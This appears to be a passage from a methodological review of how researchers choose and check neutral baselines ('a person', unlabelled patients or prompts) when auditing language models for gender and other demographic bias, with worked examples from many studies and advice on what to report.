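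A baseline doesn't have to be neutral to be useful. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat, so the scale gives correct differences in temperature, but 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10. Similarly, on a scale with men at 0 and women at 1, the difference between them is one unit wherever "person" falls. But "person" isn't a true zero, so it is a mistake to compare distances from it and conclude that women are more than twice as unusual as men. The mistake is easy to make with classifier accuracy because accuracy has no direction. It measures how well the classifier can separate two sets of texts, but not whether women and men lie on opposite sides of the baseline.

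Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, liken choosing a baseline to choosing a control condition in an experiment, since both depend on the question. They asked whether a model reacts to gender or to any change in wording. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence instead, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

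Replacing "woman" with "person" in a prompt changes the wording as well as the meaning, and either change could affect the comparison. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang describe their default as specific to a model and a context, which makes it a reasonable choice for that purpose. It supports the claim that GPT-4's nonbinary posters strayed further from the topic than its unspecified ones, but not a ranking of men and women by how far GPT-4 treats each as normal.

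### Personas compared with "a human"

In benchmarks that test how well a model performs in a role, the baseline is often a human, an assistant or no one in particular. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told models to adopt 19 identities, such as "a woman" or "a physically-disabled person", and gave them 24 sets of questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Their main baseline was "a human". With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, accuracy for "a human" was not significantly different from accuracy with no identity. Most identities did significantly worse, and accuracy dropped by more than 35% for the physically disabled person. It did not drop significantly for the man, the woman or the Caucasian person.

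The researchers see this as a hint of how the model interprets "human", but it is a weak one because two identities can lead to the same accuracy for different reasons. The woman identity scored highest of the 19, so the results don't suggest that the model interpreted "human" as a man. An even mix of women and men would also have matched both.

The finding about disability doesn't depend on the "human" baseline. When Gupta and colleagues compared the disabled person directly with an able-bodied one, accuracy was 33% lower on average for the disabled person, and the difference was significant for 23 of the 24 sets of questions. The questions also have correct answers, so refusing to do arithmetic because of a disability is a mistake whatever the baseline. The headline count of biased identities depends more on the baseline, because the researchers called an identity biased if it did significantly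 worse than "a human" on at least one set of questions. Fewer identities fell below the baseline when they used "an average human" instead.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 identities in seven models with a prompt that assigned no role and with 30 controls, which were "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. The controls mostly scored close to the prompt with no role, while the identities varied far more. For GPT-3.5, the best and worst identities differed by 38.56 percentage points on a test of common misconceptions. That gap is too large to be a quirk of wording, and it doesn't depend on the baseline because it compares one identity with another.

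An assistant has no obvious gender, so using "a helpful assistant" as the baseline avoids the problem with "person". But replacing "a woman" with "a helpful assistant" also changes the role from a member of the public to a service, so any difference may have little to do with women. On a test of social bias, the researchers ranked all 193 versions of the prompt, including the one without a role, from least to most biased and separately from most to least accurate.

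| Role given to the model | Rank for bias | Rank for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 98 | 123 |
| None | 165 | 127 |
| Man | 178 | 167 |

With no role, the models ranked closer to the man for bias and closer to the woman for accuracy. Ranks can make small differences look large, especially where the 30 control prompts cluster together. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that a model without a role answers as a man would. A researcher who looked only at bias could have argued for a male default, or for a female one by looking only at accuracy.

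### Patients of unstated gender

Medical researchers use a similar design to test whether a model treats patients fairly. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 cases and presented each in 34 versions to ten models. The control version gave no information about the patient's gender, race, income or similar characteristics, and the other 33 added labels for such characteristics. Every result is an odds ratio relative to the control. For example, the odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control, and 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women.

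Tessler, Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, used the same design for patients with dizziness, and *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* used a similar one for 500 emergency cases. The conclusions of such audits depend on how a model fills in the control patient's unstated traits, more for some groups than for others. Doctors rarely write that a patient has a home, so it is reasonable for a model to treat the control patient as having one. Comparing a homeless patient with the control is therefore close to comparing them with a housed patient. The same reasoning applies to transgender patients, because most patients are not transgender and notes seldom say so. There is no similarly obvious default for whether the control patient is a man or a woman.

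Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment for 10% of men, 14% of women and 17% of transgender women. If it treats the control as a man, the odds ratio is 1.84 for transgender women and 1.47 for women. If it treats the control as a woman, these fall to 1.26 and 1. How the model treats the control therefore changes the size of the apparent disparity for transgender women, but not its direction, and determines whether any disparity appears for women.

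The control can't affect comparisons between two labelled groups, because it cancels out when one odds ratio is divided by the other. The published odds ratios were 1.63 for Black patients without a home and 1.50 for Black transgender women, so the odds of a recommendation were about 1.09 times as high for the first group. But if adding any personal detail made the models more likely to recommend an assessment, every labelled group would look worse off than the control.

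Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested which sex models assign to a patient when a case doesn't mention it. They wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis, and told four models to answer "male" or "female". GPT-4o mini chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four always chose "male" for cardiology and urology and "female" for psychiatry. If an audit covered both heart disease and depression and left the control patient's sex unstated, models might default to a man in some cases and a woman in others.

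These figures are less precise than the published margins of error suggest. Those margins treat each model's 500 answers as independent, but the answers come from only 50 cases, each repeated ten times. If the repeats are accounted for, the margin for Claude is about 14 percentage points either way, and that range includes an even split. The 50 cases also cover 44 specialties, so most specialties have just one case, and "always" may mean ten answers about the same patient.

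The models may not assign a sex unless they have to. When Tsintsiper and colleagues let them abstain, GPT-4o mini abstained every time, Claude in 84% of answers, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. These results make a strong hidden assumption about the patient's sex less likely but don't rule one out, because a model can abstain from naming the sex and still recommend the tests it would recommend for a man.

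When a model has to invent patients, it may make most of them men. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* reports that 64.7% of the patients GPT-3.5 invented were men, as were 92.8% of those from a newer GPT-4 model. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, GPT-4's cases included more men than US data would predict for 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions. This fits the answers about cardiology, but the mostly male cohorts differ from GPT-4o mini's choices, which were mostly female overall. The gender a model gives an unspecified patient seems to depend on the model, the disease and the task.

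An unspecified gender also doesn't always produce a result between those for male and female. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) assigned the models themselves a female, male or unspecified gender and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to a diagnosis. In neurology, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes in 0% of cases as a woman, 33.3% as a man and 50% with an unspecified gender. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six cases. But if the pattern is real, no mix of the male and female answers could produce the unspecified one, so this baseline would fall outside the scale from 0 to 1. Telling a model that its gender is unspecified may also have a different effect from not mentioning gender.

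Other audits rely less on an unlabelled patient. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests how models prioritise emergency patients, mainly compares pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's gender and name. It also includes a version that gives neither, but its gender result doesn't depend on that version.

Such pairs still need a control for wording. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an audit that used them to argue that models were sensitive to a patient's gender and to the style of the text. When they compared the changes in the models' answers with the changes caused by harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The same method detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the method isn't too weak to find one.

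These audits don't establish whether models treat a patient of unstated gender as they would a man or a woman. Tsintsiper and colleagues came close to testing this. They had male, female and neutral versions of all 50 cases, but asked for diagnoses only for the male and female ones.

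## Ways to choose and check a baseline

If Tsintsiper and colleagues had also asked for diagnoses in their neutral cases, they could have checked whether the models treated those patients more like men or more like women. Depending on their question, researchers who suspect a baseline isn't neutral can also use several baselines, do without one, build one from labelled groups, or compare the model with people.

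| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| How does adding "woman" change an ordinary prompt? | Use the unlabelled prompt and measure where it falls |
| Does the answer depend on how the baseline is worded? | Use several unlabelled prompts |
| Does the model treat women and men differently? | Compare the two directly |
| How do women's results differ from those of a given population? | Average over labelled groups |
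| Is the model's gender gap larger than people's? | Compare with human data |

### Finding where the baseline falls

To locate a baseline, researchers run the same prompt with and without labels and see which labelled results the unlabelled ones resemble. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel did this for political opinions, giving six models the same survey questions with and without a sentence about the asker, such as "I'm an ordinary American answering a survey". Audits of political bias usually give a chatbot such questions without saying who is asking, and find that its answers lean left.

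Researchers measured how far each model's answers were from those of real Democrats on 30 questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans. A positive number in the table means that describing the asker moved the model's answers away from the Democrats'.

| Asker | Average shift, six models | Shift for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 | +0.014 |
| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 | +0.059 |
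| Retiree | +0.032 | +0.113 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 | +0.143 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 | +0.644 |

On average across models, answers to the unlabelled prompt were close to those given to the student, the retiree and the ordinary American, and far from those given to the conservative Republican. But GPT-5's unlabelled answers were closest to those it gave a progressive Democrat. Without GPT-5, the average shift for the ordinary American drops from 0.035 to 0.013. Figures for a single model are rough with only 30 questions, but GPT-5's result is a reason for researchers to locate the baseline separately for each model.

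A baseline can also be close to several labels. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar, usually because the questions were multiple-choice. On a larger set of questions, introducing the asker as an academic researcher barely changed the answers. The unlabelled prompt therefore gives similar answers to prompts from a researcher, a student or a retiree, and the answers alone can't show which asker the model assumes.

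The same problem arises with gender when men and women get similar results. If a model recommends a test to 31% of men, 30% of women and 33% of patients of unstated gender, the baseline is closer to the rate for men, but this is very little evidence of a male default. Researchers should report the gap between the labelled groups along with the baseline's distance from each.

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, looked for defaults in a wider range of traits. They had GPT-4o write 100 scenarios with two characters, such as an employee who wants a supervisor's approval for a presentation, and had five models write one character's reply. They used cosine distance to compare the replies written with and without demographic labels. The label whose replies were closest to the unlabeled ones counted as the default.

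The paper's abstract describes the default persona as male, but the results for gender are mixed. For the character who replied, the male label was closest in two models and the female label in two. In all four, the character being addressed in the closest match was a man. The evidence for an able-bodied default is stronger, since the able-bodied label was closest for both characters in all five models.

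Counting only the closest label also hides how small the margin was. For GPT-4o mini, the distances for different identities within a category such as gender or race typically varied by only about 0.01. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much two replies to the same prompt would differ.

A score with a direction is easier to interpret than a distance. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) scored stories for gender bias. Compared with a neutral persona, male personas raised the score more than female personas lowered it. The neutral persona therefore fell between the two on this score, closer to the female one, though a different score could place it elsewhere.

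### Using several baselines

Researchers can use several baselines to test whether a result depends on the baseline's wording. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) tested four versions of Parler-TTS, a program that reads text aloud in a style the user describes. They gave it instructions such as "Act like a nurse" and counted the male and female voices. As baselines, they used an empty instruction, four variants of "Act like a person" (including "an ordinary person" and "an average person") and ten sentences about things like snow and campfires.

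| Version | Female voices, empty instruction | Female voices, four "person" instructions | Female voices, ten neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 | 76% | 72–93% | 37–97% |
| Mini v1 | 71% | 57–81% | 75–93% |
| Mini v0.1 | 12% | 4–20% | 8–34% |
| Mini Expresso | 21% | 15–49% | 32–89% |

The baselines often disagreed. Mini Expresso produced mostly male voices for the empty instruction, but mostly female ones for eight of the ten neutral sentences and an even split for another. Similar wordings could also give very different results. In Mini Expresso, "an ordinary person" led to 19% female voices and "a regular person" to 49%. In Large v1, a sentence about the sun setting behind mountains led to 37% female voices and one about an orange and pink sunset to 97%, so a sentence that mentions nobody is evidently not always neutral.

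Kuan and Lee labelled the voices with a program that agreed with the majority of three human listeners on 391 of 400 recordings, so its mistakes can't explain gaps this large.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Mini Expresso used a female voice for a fisherman 39% of the time, which is a female lean compared with the empty instruction (21%) but a male lean compared with the average neutral sentence (64%). Kuan and Lee describe "fisherman" as consistently biased towards men. That bias holds against all 15 baselines in Large v1 and Mini v1, but not in the other two versions. The result for "nurse" doesn't depend on which of the 15 baselines is used, because the word led to more female voices than any of them in every version.

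Using several baselines takes more runs, and it doesn't tell researchers which to rely on when the results differ. They should choose a main baseline before seeing the results and report the others as well. Sometimes the wording will make little difference. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested alternative phrasings of persona prompts and found that phrasing had a significant effect on the distance between models' and people's opinions in only two of five models.

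Baselines can also differ in how much they specify. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares detailed personas with the survey question alone, the question plus a country ("You are from USA") and the question plus one trait ("You are Male"). This comparison can show whether a detailed persona adds anything beyond a single label, but the model's default when given only the question is still unknown.

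### Comparing labelled groups

A direct comparison of women and men avoids the default, but it misses any effect that both labels share. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request for a message asking "my female / male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. It has 150 requests for messages and 150 for political arguments, each in two versions, which makes 600 answers per model. An unlabelled version would have added 300.

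The pairs need to differ in only one trait. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared the career advice that chatbots gave to people of different genders, ages and origins. GPT-4 hedged more when it answered younger men than when it answered older women born in the United States. That difference could be due to gender, age or both.

Comparing every group with every other makes false positives more likely. Two genders, two age groups and two origins make eight identities and 28 pairs, so one or two differences would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. One of the reported differences, in how positive the advice was for older immigrant women and younger immigrant men, only just reached significance (p = 0.047), so it is weak evidence unless the researchers had picked that pair in advance.

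Comparing labelled groups directly with each other can also change which group stands out. When *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* used a classifier to distinguish labelled groups, male personas were the easiest to identify and nonbinary ones the hardest. In the forum posts from *CoMPosT*, men and women were the hardest to distinguish from "a person". The two papers used different models and tasks, so the baseline may not be the only reason their results differ.

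### Averaging over labelled groups

If a study needs a single reference point, researchers can calculate one from labelled groups. Let f be the result for women, m the result for men and w the weight of women in the average. The baseline is then

b = wf + (1 − w)m

and the distances from it are

f − b = (1 − w)(f − m)

b − m = w(f − m)

With only two groups, the model's answers determine the gap between women and men, but the weight each group gets in the baseline determines which group is further from it. For example, if a chatbot advises 40% of women and 20% of men to see a specialist, the gap is 20 percentage points under any weighting, and the group with less weight is further from the baseline.

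| Weight of women | Baseline | Women, compared with baseline | Men, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 16 points higher | 4 points lower |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points higher | 10 points lower |
| 80% | 36% | 4 points higher | 16 points lower |

The chatbot's advice is the same in every row. If the first row seems to show that the model treats women as the exception, that is only because of the choice of weights.

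With a third group, the weights can even reverse a result. Suppose the chatbot also gives this advice to 70% of nonbinary people. If all three groups have equal weight, the baseline is 43% and women are slightly below it. If nonbinary people get 1% of the weight and women and men split the rest evenly, the baseline is 30% and women are well above it. Both choices are defensible, since the first treats the groups equally and the second resembles a population, but readers need to know which one the researchers used.

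Survey researchers often take the weights from real samples, so the baseline is only as representative as the sample. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) simulates opinion in a country such as Moldova by turning World Values Survey respondents there into personas and averaging the model's answers for them. It compares this average with the model's answers when prompted to respond as a typical human. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses profiles of real respondents, but has the model choose one answer for each and counts the results.

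If a model generated the people for a baseline, its own gender default would affect the result. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models generated personas from answers to a personality test. The personas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 skewed female, those from two Llama models skewed male, and 29% of GPT-4o's were non-binary. An average over these personas would weight genders differently for each model, using weights that nobody chose.

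Even with well-chosen weights, the average describes what people get when the prompt labels their gender. If mentioning any gender changes the answers, the average will differ from what people get from an ordinary prompt with no label.

### Comparing models with people

None of these designs shows whether a model's gap between women and men is larger than the gap among people. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, using a personality test of 100 statements. In January 2026, they told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked them to rate how well each statement fitted. They ran this 400 times for each combination of model, sex and language (English, Korean, Chinese or Japanese).

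The human figures come from a study of 48 countries in which people rated themselves. Women scored higher than men on emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality, with a gap of d = 0.41 in South Korea and 0.98 in the United States. Claude Opus 4.5's gap was 2.04 in Korean, about five times the South Korean figure, and 1.49 in English. The Korean model HyperCLOVA X had a gap of only 0.16 in Korean.

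A direct comparison would have found the gap in Claude's ratings but couldn't have shown that it was much larger than the gap among Koreans. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the models rated an imaginary candidate and the people rated themselves.

The spread of the scores also affects d, because the same difference gives a larger d when the spread is smaller. The spread for people is the variation from one person to another, while the spread for a model is the variation between repeated ratings of the same bare description, which may be much smaller. If women score 0.3 points higher, d is 0.5 when the spread is 0.6 and 2 when the spread is 0.15. Claude's d could therefore be large partly because its ratings vary so little, so it would be useful to report the difference in points as well.

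In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared models and people more closely by giving them the same task. They had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, first without a demographic label and then as a person of a given gender, race, age or education. They compared the results with ratings from 971 people.

They compared all the ratings instead of just the averages because two groups can have the same average even when their ratings are distributed differently. In one example, of the four men who rated a comment for offensiveness, two gave it the second-lowest rating and two gave it the middle one. Of the four women, two rated it not offensive, one gave it the middle rating and one gave it the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, both averages are 0.375, although the women were much more divided.

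When the prompt had no label, the models showed no clear gender default on these tasks. Their ratings were about equally close to men's and women's, with average differences below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did show a racial default, since their ratings were closer to White people's than to Black people's, by 0.047 on average for the models tuned to follow instructions.

In one case, adding gender labels made the models' ratings match people's less closely. Women rated the comments 0.003 more offensive than the overall human average, and men 0.006 more. Adding "woman" to the prompt raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.039, while adding "man" lowered them by 0.004. Comparing only the two labeled prompts would have shown a gender gap of 0.043, but not that people's ratings lack such a gap.

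Human data don't provide a single correct baseline for "person". Suppose a model makes 60% of its characters men when the prompt doesn't specify gender. That is higher than the share of men in the population, but lower than in many of the experiments, where at least two thirds of the characters readers imagined were men. Researchers have to decide whether the model should match the population or the characters readers imagine.

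### What else a label changes

All the designs that use labels assume that "woman" changes only gender, but it may also change how old or rich the person seems. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of side effect in users simulated by language models. Changing a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed that user's choice between a bright orange phone case and a grey one.

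The obvious remedy is to specify the other trait in the prompt. Ren and colleagues tried this with five open-weight models and 477 invented situations. When the prompt stated a definite preference, such as a liking for muted colours, changing the target trait shifted the probability of an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of situations. When the prompt said the user had no preference, shifts this large occurred in 38% to 76% of situations, depending on the model.

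The users passed this test if their colour choices stayed the same when their attitude to risk changed, even if they didn't choose each colour half the time. The models often failed even when they could correctly report that the user had no colour preference, so asking a model whether it has understood the persona isn't enough.

These side effects can distort the result a study is meant to measure. In another test, simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. According to the prompt, the brochure colours were random. Changing the investor from cautious to risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was brightly coloured, but by only 70 when the colours were swapped.

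Ren and colleagues tested attitudes to risk and time, not gender, so the size of the effect may differ for "woman" and "man". But their results suggest that adding "of no particular age" to both prompts may not keep age constant. Writing "a 40-year-old woman" and "a 40-year-old man" is more likely to work, though the result then applies only to 40-year-olds. Repeating the comparison at several ages would help. Specific details can also interfere with the trait under study. In Qwen3-32B, one set of stated preferences reduced the target trait's effect on the choices it was meant to influence to 82% of its usual size.

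### Instructions about gender

Someone who wants varied stories can tell a chatbot to "use they" or "vary the gender". These instructions may improve the output, but they don't provide a neutral baseline because the new prompt has its own default, which researchers would still have to measure.

Kuan and Lee tested three such instructions for their speech models. Adding "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female" tended to turn male-leaning occupations into female-leaning ones in all four versions. "Paying attention to diversity" reduced the lean for some occupations but increased or reversed it for others. Kazemi and colleagues found a similar overshoot with film and podcast scripts.

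The instruction "use they" removes "he" and "she" from a story, but the character may still be called Daniel, and readers may still picture a man. Mentioning gender can also change a model's answers, as Gao and Kreiss found with prompts that resembled bias tests. If researchers add the instruction only to the baseline, they can't separate its effect from the effect of the missing label.

### What to report

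Whichever design researchers choose, readers need the exact wording of every prompt. "A person" and "someone" are not interchangeable, as Balestri found with images. Törnberg and Schimmel print each sentence they added about the asker, so others can repeat the test or try different wording. Readers also need any instruction that comes before the prompt, such as telling the model to act as a hiring manager.

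The exact model version and the date of use matter because defaults differ between models and can change with an update. The name "Claude" alone is too vague. Choi and colleagues give the full version name, claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and the month they used it.

Researchers should count the genders the baseline produced, including the answers that show none. In the German texts that Gnadt and colleagues collected, Mistral Nemo had the highest share of answers showing no gender, at 9%, but in other tasks such answers can be the majority. If the task doesn't reveal a gender, as with medical advice, researchers can instead report how close the unlabelled results are to those for women and men.

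A study can report its prompt, sampling and counts in a sentence or two: "We sent 'Write a story about a person' to the model 400 times on 3 March, in a new conversation each time. The main character was a man in 212 stories, a woman in 148 and of no stated gender in 40."
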